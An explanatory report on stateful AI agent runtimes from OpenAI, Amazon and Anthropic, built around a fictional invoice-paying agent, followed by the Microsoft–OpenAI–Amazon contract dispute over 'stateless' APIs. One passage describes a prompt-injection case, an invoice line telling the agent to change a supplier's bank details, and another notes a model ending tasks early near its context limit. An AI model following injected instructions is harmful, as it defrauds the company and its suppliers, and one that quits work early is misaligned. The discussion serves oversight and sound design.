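# Stateful AI runtimes and what they change for AI governance

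## What is the difference between a stateless model call and a stateful runtime?

A stateful runtime is a hosted service that runs an AI agent and keeps the agent's history, progress, files, permissions and tool connections from one step to the next. The language model inside it keeps none of these. Companies reach most language models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. In its basic form, this interface is stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing between requests and the caller must send everything relevant each time. During 2025 and 2026, cloud providers and model vendors, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, began selling stateful runtimes. An agent running on one can work for hours or days inside a company's software, using its own account.

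### What happens in one call

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. To use the model, a program sends it text, such as standing instructions, a question and perhaps a document. The provider's computers use the weights to process that text and produce an answer one token (a fragment of text) at a time. This doesn't change the weights, so the next request, from this customer or any other, starts from the same weights.

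To carry on a conversation, an application therefore has to send the model the earlier messages along with each new one. Suppose a customer types that her order number is 4471, gets a reply, and then asks where the order is. If the application sends only the second message, the model doesn't have the order number. So the application sends the first message again, then the model's reply, then the new question. MLflow's *Managing State in AI Agents*, a guide from the makers of a tool for monitoring AI applications, explains that whenever a model seems to remember something, a program has just sent it that information again.

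If every exchange adds k tokens and each call resends the full history, the nth call carries nk tokens, and the first n calls together carry kn(n + 1)/2. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, the fiftieth call carries 100,000 tokens, and all fifty together carry 2.55 million. Providers reduce the computation by caching, which means reusing earlier work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt. Caching doesn't give the model any information beyond what is in the prompt. A model can also read only a limited amount at once, so long histories eventually need compaction, which replaces the history with a summary that fits.

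A stateless call keeps nothing in the model or the interface to it, but the provider may still log requests for billing or to detect abuse. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon also depend on the word "stateless", which they use as a commercial term rather than an engineering one.

### What the runtime puts around the model

Many tasks need only a single model call. MLflow recommends single calls for jobs like sorting messages into categories or pulling a date out of a form, where retaining nothing is an advantage. But matching a month of a company's supplier invoices against its bank payments takes hundreds of steps, involves several systems and stalls whenever somebody has to answer an email. An agent, which is a model run in a loop, might do this job. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for the next choice.

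The program that runs this loop is called the harness. A model can only produce text, so when it "searches the ledger" it writes a search request in an agreed format. The harness reads the request, runs the search, adds the result to the next prompt, and determines whether to continue. A session is one continuing piece of agent work, with its own record of events and its own working environment. The invoice session might run from Monday to Wednesday, while the department's application stores little more than a reference number for it. OpenAI tells developers who use its Agents API, a runtime it opened in September 2026, to store a session ID, which they can use to send follow-up messages and fetch saved work.

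To compare two spreadsheets, the agent may write a short program and run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can also keep files. Its requests to the ledger and the bank can pass through a tool gateway, a service that allows, refuses or records each one. The agent needs credentials to log in to those systems, and it has its own identity if the account belongs to it rather than to an employee or a program that many people share. The finance manager might let the agent write to suppliers on her behalf but not approve payments. This is a delegation, a grant that lets an agent act for a named person within stated limits. The fact that one supplier always bills in euros can go into a memory store, which keeps information after a session ends so that the harness can give it to the model in later sessions.

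Nearly everything in this arrangement reaches the model as text, and models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are working on. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. For example, an invoice might contain a line telling whoever processes it to change the supplier's bank details. A model that only drafts answers would at worst draft a bad one, but an agent with a login to the accounts system could make the change. If the fraudulent details were also saved to the memory store, next month's session would start with them.

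Vendors use these words differently. OpenAI's *Agents API* documentation uses "agent" for a configuration (the model, its instructions and its tools) and "environment" for the sandbox or computer. It uses "session" for the thing working on the invoices, which most people would call the agent.

### Three kinds of state, none of them in the model

State is the information a system needs to continue from where it left off. MLflow divides an agent's state into four tiers. Two of them, facts about a user and knowledge the agent builds up over time, outlast the session. For oversight, it is enough to group those two together and distinguish three kinds of state: the conversation, the progress of a task, and what the service keeps across tasks.

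The conversation is the messages between the user and the model, plus the intermediate results the model needs to stay coherent. Progress is where the work stands: 212 invoices matched, a half-finished spreadsheet in the sandbox, one approval outstanding, and an email already sent to a supplier. The third kind of state is the note about euros.

Each tier of state fails in a different way. An agent that loses the conversation asks the same question again, which is annoying. One that loses its progress may send the supplier a second email or a second payment, because nothing in its prompt shows that the first was sent. An error in memory kept across tasks can go unnoticed until it affects a task assigned by someone who never saw the session it came from. Clearing a chat also doesn't necessarily remove the files in the sandbox or the entry in the memory store. MLflow advises developers to give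 each tier its own store and expiry rules, and to attach a record of its origin to every stored memory.

When a product "remembers" its users, the model has not learned anything, although people easily suppose it has. In the usual arrangement, which MLflow sketches in a few lines of code, a program loads the session's saved state, builds a prompt from a summary, the recent exchanges and the new input, and makes an ordinary stateless call to the model. The program then adds the answer to the record, condenses the older part if the record has grown too long, and saves it. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents works the same way, with a session object that stores the history and supplies it on each run. A developer can inspect, edit or clear that object to build an undo button or an audit feature. If an exchange is removed from the object, the agent continues as if it had never happened, even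 though the model is unchanged.

Large services run on many machines. If a session's history is stored on only one machine and the next request goes to another, the agent loses all of that history, a common failure that MLflow calls "localized amnesia". Both machines run the same model, so the problem is where the history is stored, and shared storage fixes it.

A company can therefore replace the model under an agent and keep the agent's memories, or delete those memories without retraining anything. For the same reason, testing the model alone will not reveal what a particular agent has stored. Traces of old sessions might enter a later model's weights if the vendor chose to train on them, but running the agent does not cause that training.

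### From Assistants to the Agents API

Hosted state predates the current products. OpenAI launched its Assistants API at its 2023 developer conference (Winsome Marketing, *OpenAI Just Killed Its First API*). The API let developers store a conversation on OpenAI's servers and add to it, whereas Chat Completions, the company's main interface at the time, required the whole history with every request. The Assistants API never left beta. OpenAI's *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025), which gave developers a year to migrate, describes the API as an "early take on how agents could be built", from before reasoning models.

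OpenAI introduced the Responses API on 11 March 2025 to replace the Assistants API. A Korean developer guide, youngju.dev's *OpenAI Responses API와 Agents SDK 실전 가이드* (2026), summarises OpenAI's pitch as the simplicity of Chat Completions combined with the tool use of Assistants, including built-in web search, file search and computer control. OpenAI later carried over persistent conversations and a place to run code from Assistants. It shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*.

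In July 2025 Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), previewed AgentCore, a set of infrastructure services for running agents, storing their memories, managing their identities and connecting them to tools. AgentCore is part of Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from various makers. Customers could choose which model and harness to use with AgentCore.

The two lines met on 27 February 2026, when the companies announced a jointly built product in OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) and a parallel post by Amazon. OpenAI's argument was that stateless interfaces leave each development team to work out for itself how to store state, call tools, handle errors and safely resume a long task. The new environment would do this for them, by means of a "working context" that carries four things forward:

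- memory and history
- the state of tools and workflows
- the agent's use of its environment
- the boundaries of its identity and permissions

The first three items on that list are roughly what engineers already meant by state. The fourth is different because, if the runtime carries permissions from step to step, what an agent may do is part of the stored state, and whoever operates the runtime helps enforce it. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also described state as covering memory, identity, tools and computing power, and said that "there's nothing else like that today". He was promoting a product that customers could not yet use, which OpenAI promised "soon" and Amazon within a few months. Hosted conversations were more than two years old by then, and AgentCore already offered memory and identity. Only the combination, built around OpenAI's models and inside the customer's AWS environment,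 could fairly be called new.

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI went further on its own and opened the harness behind Codex, its coding agent, to all developers as a public beta (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). OpenAI runs the harness and compacts long histories automatically. The sandbox can be OpenAI's, a partner's or the customer's own. OpenAI says the infrastructure can keep agents running reliably for days, but it supports this with its experience of Codex and customer testimonials, not published measurements of reliability. Over three years, the record of the work moved from the customer's program to the vendor's service, and the program that decides the next step later moved there too.

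### Why lasting state matters more than it did

The difference matters mainly because agents can now do long jobs. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of these jobs by the time a human expert would need for them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is likely to succeed half the time. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

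The 27 hours measure a task's difficulty, and METR expressly says they are not the time an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task might take an agent part of a day. The measure is relevant to state because of what METR counts as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since they can easily be split up. METR's main example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Disconnected calls can't do this work because they keep no record of earlier attempts. In its own tests, METR runs each model inside a scaffold, its word for a harness, which keeps that record, provides tools and manages the loop. The published horizons therefore measure a model together with a small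 runtime.

The trend is more reliable than the exact number. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained and come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. An agent working at its 50% horizon fails on half its attempts, sometimes after a long series of actions, and outside a test those actions may have changed real systems.

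That prospect makes the runtime a matter for governance. With a single call, the application holds the history, a person can read the answer before anyone acts on it, and stopping means not sending another request. A runtime can divide these powers among several parties. On OpenAI's Agents API, OpenAI runs the harness and keeps the session, the customer may run the sandbox, and the ledger or mailbox the agent acts on can belong to a third company. Customers can delete sessions, but the service does not support Zero Data Retention, the arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. Running the sandbox in-house does not change that. Control points are the places in a system where someone can see, permit, limit, stop or undo what an agent does. Here different parties hold them, and each may not know what the others can do. Governing a runtime therefore requires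 working out who holds each control point and who can erase the data it stores.

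## How does a stateful runtime carry out a task that lasts for days?

Suppose the invoice agent is also given a task that lasts from Monday to Wednesday. It reads suppliers' emails and attached PDF invoices, checks each invoice against the company's ledger, waits for the finance manager to approve the payments, and then pays. The company is fictional, but it could build this agent on services that exist in December 2026. The task can continue for three days without any part of the system running continuously, because the runtime, or the company's own code, stores enough information to resume it. Each model call is short, the sandbox may stop overnight, and the copy of the harness that started on Monday may have crashed by Tuesday.

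### Who runs the loop

AgentCore Runtime is an AWS service that runs customers' agents on AWS's machines. The customer packages its agent's code in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Each session gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own computing power, memory and files, according to AWS's *Host agent or tools with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*. The harness is usually the customer's program, and it runs inside the microVM with the files it works on.

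On the Agents API, OpenAI runs the harness regardless of who provides the sandbox. An agent can also work without a sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Architecture*. If the customer provides the sandbox, a program called an executor runs inside it. The executor connects out to OpenAI, carries out the commands it receives and returns the results.

Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents originally ran everything in one container. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineering account of the service, reports that this didn't work because sessions were lost when their containers failed, and the failures were hard to diagnose. A bug in the harness, a lost network packet and an offline container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container, but the container often held user data, so in practice Anthropic couldn't debug it.

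Anthropic then split the service into parts that can fail separately. The session is now an append-only log. The harness, which calls Anthropic's model Claude, runs outside the container. It uses the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. A session that needs no sandbox no longer waits for one to start, and Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first token fell by roughly 60%. The record also survives when the machine fails, which helps oversight. AWS provides tracing on AgentCore, but the customer has to save the conversation outside the microVM to get the same protection.

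Other vendors are building similar services. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) compares AgentCore with Microsoft's Foundry hosted agents, which also give each session a virtual machine and restore its files after a break. oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an AI-written Japanese news item that cites AWS's announcement, reports that on 1 December 2026 AWS previewed a version of Managed Agents that runs the agent's tools and code in the customer's own AWS account.

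### Monday morning: the session and its walls

The finance department's application opens the session. It can do this automatically, because OpenAI lets customers schedule recurring runs that either create a new session or continue an old one. The runtime first stores the configuration, which consists of the model, instructions and tools the company has chosen. Staff with access to the application's account can read this configuration.

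Managed Agents, like the Agents API, issues the session ID. On AgentCore, the application creates the ID, and AWS creates a microVM when a request first carries it. Later requests with the same ID go to the same microVM. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* says that AWS keeps sessions separate but leaves it to the customer's software to check which user a session belongs to. If the application sends a payroll clerk's request under the invoice session's ID, the request reaches the microVM that holds the supplier files.

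Within those limits, sessions are strongly separated, at least as AWS describes it. One session's agent can't read another's memory or disk, and AWS terminates the microVM and clears its memory when the session ends. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes likewise give each session a separate workspace. But since November 2026, AgentCore customers have been able to attach their own storage to an agent and choose whether each session gets its own folder or all sessions share one (AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*).

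InfoQ reports that AWS has also added a second kind of machine, called Instances, on which several agents can work on one host and exchange files through a shared directory. In the invoice case, one agent might read the PDFs and another prepare the payments. They don't have to pass every file through a formal request, but the second agent can then access anything the first saves from a supplier's PDF. OpenAI says that, in sandboxes customers run themselves, agents that share an environment can access the same files and credentials.

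### Monday afternoon: calls, results and the log

Each prompt contains the standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, any notes from a memory store, the history and whatever has just arrived. The company writes the instructions, but the harness determines how to combine these pieces and what to leave out. OpenAI's harness, for example, loads the descriptions of some tools only when the agent needs them. OpenAI publishes the code, so a customer can at least read how the harness assembles a prompt.

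The model's first output is a request to fetch new emails. The harness can send a request like this to one of three places, and the choice affects who holds the data. Commands and file operations run in the sandbox. For an outside service, such as the email provider, the harness can call a remote server directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The company can also define its own tool. The session then passes the request to the company's application, which runs it and returns an answer. A company that doesn't want a vendor's systems to log in to its ledger would choose this last route, though the vendor still stores the question and the answer.

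The PDFs go into the sandbox as files. The agent can write a short program that extracts the supplier, the amount and the due date and passes only those to the model. The model then has much less to read, but it will miss a note on page two that the amount is in dispute, unless the program extracts that too.

On Managed Agents, the harness writes each step to the session log as it happens. The events listed in Anthropic's *Reference* include messages, tool calls, tool results, approvals, errors, and the start and end of every model call. The company can read the whole history through the API. Each event has a time field, which is blank while the event is queued and which the service fills in after processing it (Anthropic's *Session event stream*). Suppose the manager writes "hold everything from Brandt" and the agent pays Brandt, a supplier, a minute later. A reviewer can use these times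 to check whether the agent had received the message before it paid.

The log is less complete than Anthropic's description of it as a record of "everything that happened". Models often produce intermediate reasoning, called thinking, before they answer. The log shows that thinking took place but doesn't include its content. It can also contain a placeholder for material that Anthropic withholds under its own policy. OpenAI separates live events, which report work in progress, from saved items, which are finished messages and tool calls. OpenAI says that after a lost connection, a customer can recover completed work but not every intermediate event. A reviewer can therefore usually establish what the agent did, but has less evidence of why.

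### Tuesday: a history too long to resend

By Tuesday afternoon the agent has taken 200 steps, and each has added about 1,000 tokens to the history. If every call resends the whole history, the total is kn(n + 1)/2 as before, which comes to 1,000 × 200 × 201/2, or 20.1 million tokens. Only 200,000 of those tokens were new, so the model reads each one about a hundred times on average.

Caching reduces the cost of this repetition. If a token that the provider has already processed costs a fraction c of the normal price, the bill is equivalent to kn + ckn(n − 1)/2 tokens at full price. If c is one tenth, a value chosen only for illustration, 200 steps cost as much as 2.19 million full-price tokens. The cost still grows with the square of the number of steps, and the prompt still gets longer, reaching 200,000 tokens by the 200th call.

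Compaction slows the growth in tokens processed. Suppose the harness replaces the history with a 5,000-token summary after every 50 steps. The first 50 steps take 1.275 million tokens, and each later group of 50 takes 1.525 million. Reading the history to write the summaries adds about 160,000, which brings the total for 200 steps to about 6 million. The next 50 steps would add about 1.6 million tokens, compared with 11.3 million without compaction. Each compaction loses some of the saving from caching, because the summary replaces text that the provider had already processed.

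Subagents, which are agents that the main agent gives parts of the job to, have a similar effect. On the Agents API, each subagent keeps its own context, the text its model reads. Four subagents that each take 50 steps read 5.1 million tokens in total, not counting what the main agent reads to coordinate them. The main agent gets their results without rereading all the invoices behind them, so it relies on their reports much as it relies on a summary.

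With both methods, what the model reads can differ from what the log contains. Suppose that on Monday the manager tells the agent to pay Brandt only after she has spoken to the supplier about a disputed delivery. On Tuesday the harness compacts the history into a summary that omits this instruction and describes the Brandt invoice as "checked and ready to pay". On Wednesday the agent tries to pay the invoice, with the instruction no longer in its prompt. The instruction is still in the log, so a reviewer would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

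These two failures need different repairs. If the model read the instruction and ignored it, the company should trust the model less. If compaction removed the instruction, a better model might have done the same thing, and the company should keep such instructions where compaction can't remove them. On some models, Managed Agents accepts a system message that applies to every later turn. A rule built into the payment tool is safer still, because it works whether or not the model has read it.

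To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer needs to know what was in the prompt at the moment of the decision. Anthropic's log marks each compaction with an event, so the reviewer at least knows where to look. The full history also stays in the session, and the harness can fetch earlier parts of it and add them back to the prompt, but this helps only if something triggers the retrieval. The underlying problem, as Anthropic concedes, is that "it is difficult to know which tokens the future turns will need."

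The rules for shortening a history also change. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers made the harness clear the context and start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, and the resets became useless. In November 2026, the ready-made harness that AWS sells for AgentCore began summarising conversations that outgrow the model's context window. AWS warns that such defaults can change and advises customers who need fixed behaviour to configure the settings themselves. That seems worth doing for a payment agent, since a new summary rule could change which details of an invoice stay in the model's context even if nobody at the company changed anything.

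### Tuesday night: waiting for the manager

Late on Tuesday the agent asks to pay Brandt €14,200, and the payment tool requires confirmation. On Managed Agents, the service logs the call, pauses the session and lists the call as needing an answer. The company's application shows the call to the manager. The model doesn't run while the session waits for her decision. The request is stored in the log, where the company can read it. When she decides, the application sends back the call's ID with "allow" or "deny", and the session continues.

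The service receives that answer from a program, so it can't verify that a person made the decision. One code sample in Anthropic's documentation approves every pending call automatically. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but if a company copied it, the log would show calls as approved when no person had approved them.

The Agents API has a similar pause, in which the session is marked as requiring action. A webhook, an automatic message to the company's server, signals that something is waiting, and the application then retrieves the details from the session. If the program that should respond is down, the agent can keep waiting. This is the right way for a payment to fail, although the supplier may be paid late.

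The manager goes home without answering. What survives until Wednesday depends on the service:

| Service | Conversation | Files | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore, microVM | Lost with the machine unless the customer's code saved it elsewhere | Lost unless the customer set up persistent storage | Stops after 15 idle minutes by default and after 8 hours at most |
| AgentCore, Instances | The customer's code has to manage it | Available while the instance runs | Can run for up to 14 days |
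| Agents API, OpenAI's sandbox | OpenAI keeps it with the session | Available while the sandbox exists | OpenAI may delete it after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals |
| Agents API, customer's sandbox | OpenAI keeps it with the session | The customer has to preserve them | The customer decides |
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic keeps it until the customer deletes the session | A checkpoint preserves them, with installed packages | The service saves its state when the session goes idle |

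AgentCore's limits of eight hours and 14 days apply to a single machine, not to the whole task. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, a session can outlast its machine, and the next request with the same session ID starts a new machine. A three-day task can therefore run on ordinary microVMs if the agent's code saves its progress. In March 2026 AWS previewed storage that makes this easier. It keeps up to 1 GB of files per session through 14 days of inactivity (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026)). An instance that runs all night would suit this agent badly, because the agent spends so much time waiting. A cost analysis cited by InfoQ found that Instances become cheaper than microVMs only when the agent keeps the processor about 24% busy.

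On Wednesday the manager approves the payment, but the agent that resumes may differ from the one that paused. AWS says that a microVM runs the code that was current when AWS created it. If the company's developers release an update overnight, the microVM that resumes the task may run the new version. OpenAI applies changes to a saved agent only to new sessions, although a customer can switch the model for later turns of an existing session. On Managed Agents, the model and main instructions stay fixed throughout a session, but the company can replace the tools whenever the session is idle (Anthropic's *Session operations*). Anyone who wants to know which agent made a payment needs the log and a record of which code, model, instructions and tools the agent was using.

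Resuming the task restores the sandbox's files as they were on Tuesday, but the ledger and the mailbox have changed since then. If Brandt sent a credit note for €2,000 overnight, the payment call that the manager approves still contains the old amount. The payment tool should therefore check the invoice again just before it pays.

### Wednesday: how to pay only once

Managed Agents can easily recover from a harness crash because the harness writes each event to the session log. The service starts a new copy of the harness, which reads the log and continues from the last event. If the sandbox's container fails, the harness reports this to Claude as a tool error. If Claude tries again, the service builds a new container.

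Retrying a search of the ledger is harmless. Retrying a payment may not be. A payment passes through four moments:

1. The log records the agent's request to pay.
2. The payment tool sends the order to the bank.
3. The bank transfers the money.
4. The log records the result.

A crash after the first moment and a crash after the third both leave a request in the log with no result, but in the second case Brandt already has its money. The agent might pay twice if it tries again, or never pay if it gives up. The model can't resolve this by reasoning more carefully, because the record of whether the payment went through is at the bank.

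The company's own application can cause the same error. In Anthropic's sample code for custom tools, a program waits for a tool call, runs the tool and sends the result to the session. Suppose it crashes after the bank accepts the payment but before it sends the result. When it restarts, it checks the session for calls that still need a result and finds the payment among them. If it runs all of those calls, it will pay Brandt again. Anthropic ignores a second result for the same call, but that only keeps the log tidy and doesn't stop the second €14,200 from leaving the account.

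The usual remedy is to make the call idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. The payment tool attaches a unique key to the order, and the bank stores the key. If an order with the same key arrives again, the bank returns the first result and transfers nothing. OpenAI uses such keys for messages to a session, so an application that loses its connection can resend a message without giving the agent the same task twice. Neither OpenAI's keys nor Anthropic's rule about second results prevents the bank from making a duplicate transfer, so the company has to build this protection into the payment tool.

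The company also has to choose the key well. The tool call's ID would work for the restart just described, because the restarted program finds the same call. But if the first call returned an error and the model tried again, the new call would have a new ID and the bank would treat it as a new payment. The manager would see a second request for approval and might well approve it. A key made from the supplier, the invoice number and the instalment stays the same across retries. It works only for as long as the bank stores it, which matters more when a task can pause for days.

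If the bank doesn't accept keys, the tool can look for an existing payment before it sends a new one. This check is less reliable, because the first payment may not have appeared yet. Even without a crash, compaction can lead the agent to start again from the beginning if the summary leaves out a completed payment. A key derived from the invoice prevents a second payment in that case too.

OpenAI discloses limits on the recovery it offers when customers run their own sandboxes. According to its *Sandbox lifecycle*, the service doesn't restart a command killed by a lost connection, and it doesn't guarantee to recover pending input after a crash. OpenAI tells customers to check what happened before they retry. It also warns that a turn, one cycle of work within a session, can finish even though one of its tools failed, so an application that marks the invoices as paid because the turn completed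 could be wrong. In 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (Preview) FAQs* advertised "checkpointing and recovery capabilities", but AWS's later documentation says that whatever an agent holds in a microVM's memory or on its disk disappears by default when the machine stops.

### After the last payment

The session stays open after the agent pays the last invoice. On Managed Agents, it goes idle and keeps its history until somebody deletes the session. The company can also archive it, which blocks new events but preserves the record. Deletion removes the log, the sandbox and the files the agent made there, so the company should first export whatever its auditors will want. At the end of each turn, the Agents API saves copies of the agent's files in a designated output folder, and neither the agent nor the company can alter these copies. The company can download them even if the sandbox has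 expired, but OpenAI advises customers to save what they need before they delete the session.

The agent has also learned that Brandt bills in euros, which will be useful next month. On Managed Agents, a memory store appears to the agent as a folder of files. The agent can change these files by default, but the company can make the store read-only (Anthropic). The agent writes the note itself, and the session log shows the file operation. With AgentCore Memory, a separate process uses a model to pick out what to keep from the conversation, and customers can use a ready-made policy or write their own instructions for the model. This process may save something that the agent never chose to record.

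Deleting a session on Managed Agents leaves its memory stores in place. If the company deletes its old sessions in January, the note about Brandt will still be there for the next payment run, but the conversation that led the agent to write it will be gone.

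## Why did contracts between OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon turn on the word "stateless"?

Each of the invoice agent's 200 or so model calls is stateless, but the runtime around them is stateful. Between February and April 2026, this distinction helped determine what each company could sell. Microsoft's Azure cloud had the exclusive right to offer stateless access to OpenAI's models, while OpenAI and Amazon were building a stateful runtime around the same models on Amazon's cloud.

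### What Azure kept in October 2025

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019. The two companies renegotiated their relationship in 2025 and summarised the new terms on 28 October in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025). Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's restructured for-profit company, worth about $135 billion. It gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

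OpenAI could now rent machines from anyone, but it had less freedom over what it sold on them. Only Azure could offer an "API product" that OpenAI developed with another company, but "non-API products" could run on any cloud. Azure's exclusivity over the API would last until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people. As an exception, US national security customers could get API access on any cloud.

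The summary neither defines "API product" nor uses the word "stateless". A bare connection to a model is an API product, and a finished application such as ChatGPT isn't. A hosted agent runtime is harder to classify, because developers reach it through an API but it does much of what an application does.

### Two announcements on 27 February 2026

OpenAI announced Amazon's investment and the Stateful Runtime Environment together in *OpenAI and Amazon announce strategic partnership* (2026). Amazon would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion and adding $35 billion in the following months if certain conditions were met. OpenAI and AWS expanded an existing $38 billion agreement by $100 billion over eight years, and OpenAI committed to using about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. The two companies would build the runtime together and offer it on Bedrock. AWS would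 become the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of agents.

The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft each published a joint statement saying that Azure "remains the exclusive cloud provider of stateless OpenAI APIs" (OpenAI, 2026). It said Azure would host any stateless API calls to OpenAI's models that resulted from OpenAI's collaborations with third parties, including Amazon. Frontier would stay on Azure too, so AWS would be selling a product that ran on a competitor's cloud.

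The two announcements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI and Amazon said the Trainium capacity would support demand for the runtime and Frontier. Trainium is a chip for training and running models, so this suggests that OpenAI's models would run inside AWS whenever customers used either product. But under the statement with Microsoft, at least some of that work appears to go to Azure.

OpenAI and Microsoft also insisted that nothing had changed since October. But in October they had reserved API products for Azure, and now they were reserving *stateless* APIs. That is a smaller category, since it excludes stateful APIs such as the one OpenAI had offered since 2023. The contract may always have defined APIs as stateless, or each side may have accepted the word because it expected to interpret it in its own favour. The published statements fit either explanation.

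### The dispute in March

The disagreement became public less than three weeks later, on 18 March, when the Financial Times (FT) reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. According to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026), which relayed the story, Microsoft executives thought the plan to offer Frontier through AWS was unworkable and would violate the spirit of their agreement, if not the letter. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the FT that the company would sue if the agreement was breached. The companies were still trying to settle the dispute before Frontier launched.

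The FT attributed the threat to sue to unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to an earlier version of its story (Tanna, 2026). By the next day, a Microsoft spokesperson had emailed Reuters the February sentence about stateless APIs and called it a "legal obligation" that Microsoft was confident OpenAI would respect. The email confirms that Microsoft was invoking the clause, but not that it had decided to sue. Microsoft never went to court, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a publication that follows the company.

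Press accounts differ on which product was at issue. Reuters focuses on Frontier, OpenAI's own product. A trade article by Turner, *Microsoft, Amazon Clash Over OpenAI Cloud Rights*, says the dispute depended on the difference between stateless and stateful access, and therefore on the runtime. Tanna's Reuters report also paraphrases the joint statement loosely, describing Azure as the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's *models*. Omitting the words "stateless" and "APIs" makes Microsoft's right sound much wider than the one it had published.

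### Does a call inside a runtime count?

The model is stateless, but the loop that carries stored state from one step to the next is stateful. Whether Azure's exclusivity covers the runtime depends on whether the contract is about the model or the loop.

Microsoft's case is stronger if the contract is about M. The February sentence covers stateless calls that "result from a collaboration" with Amazon, which most obviously describes the calls a jointly built runtime makes to its model. The October terms also help Microsoft, since they reserve API products developed with third parties and don't exempt stateful ones. In Amazon's press release, Andy Jassy came close to describing what only Azure was supposed to sell when he said that many developers were "eager to run services powered by OpenAI models on AWS".

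On this reading, Amazon could still host the runtime, but all 200 of the invoice agent's model calls would go to Azure. That was technically feasible. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said in April that some customers were already using AgentCore with OpenAI's models by calling the models directly, outside Bedrock. They kept their agents' state on AWS and sent each prompt elsewhere.

OpenAI's case is stronger when judged by what the customer buys. A customer of the runtime submits a task and gets work back, while the model calls happen inside the runtime. Turner reports OpenAI's position that it could build products with third parties as long as they weren't primarily offered as an API, and that the Amazon deal gave no indirect access to its stateless models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights*, citing The Information, reported that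 the runtime would run the models entirely on AWS's infrastructure and that AWS didn't intend to sell access to the models directly.

The best evidence for OpenAI's position is that Microsoft agreed to the word "stateless", which would add little if the exclusivity also covered everything stateful. Microsoft also agreed that the companies' contracts had "always contemplated" collaborations like the one with Amazon.

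Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that he no longer thought of the harness and the model as entirely separate, and that OpenAI develops them together, partly in the later stages of training. This could serve as an engineering argument for the same side, because if the two are one product, it makes less sense to ask separately who may host the model call. But a model trained to work with a particular harness still receives a prompt and returns an answer, so training them together doesn't make the call stateful.

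Taken to its limit, each reading leaves one of the October clauses with little effect. If every internal model call must run on Azure, OpenAI can put only the outer layer of an AI product on another cloud, which makes its freedom to serve non-API products anywhere much less useful. If keeping some state is enough to exempt a product from Azure's exclusivity, OpenAI could attach a session ID to its ordinary API and sell it on any cloud, which would make that exclusivity nearly worthless.

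The second problem is that a flexible enough runtime contains a stateless API as a special case. Suppose a customer opens a new session, sends one prompt, reads the answer and deletes the session. There is no stored state, and if the harness adds nothing of its own, the prompt is just x and the customer receives M(x), which is what a stateless API provides. Inspecting the software therefore won't show which of the two the customer has bought. That may be why OpenAI's reported test depended on how a product was *primarily* offered. Such a test is workable, but lawyers can argue at length about a product's purpose and marketing.

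The answer would also have determined where customers' data went. Under Microsoft's reading, all the supplier correspondence and ledger entries in the invoice agent's prompts would pass through Azure. Under OpenAI's reading, they could stay inside AWS, which would matter to a company whose auditors have approved only AWS.

Much of the commentary went further than the published terms. Scott Bickley, an analyst quoted in Network World's *OpenAI's $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026), said that OpenAI was trying to exploit a "loophole" between stateless and stateful rights. He added that Microsoft would still get paid if the product was a layer that sent calls to models on Azure. The inference is reasonable, but neither company had described the arrangement that way. Bickley also said that Amazon's investment depended on the delivery of Frontier, whereas OpenAI and Amazon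 mentioned only "certain conditions", and only for the last $35 billion. Turner describes a clause that sends *all* API calls through Azure, which is broader than either public statement, and neither article quotes the contract.

### The exclusivity ends
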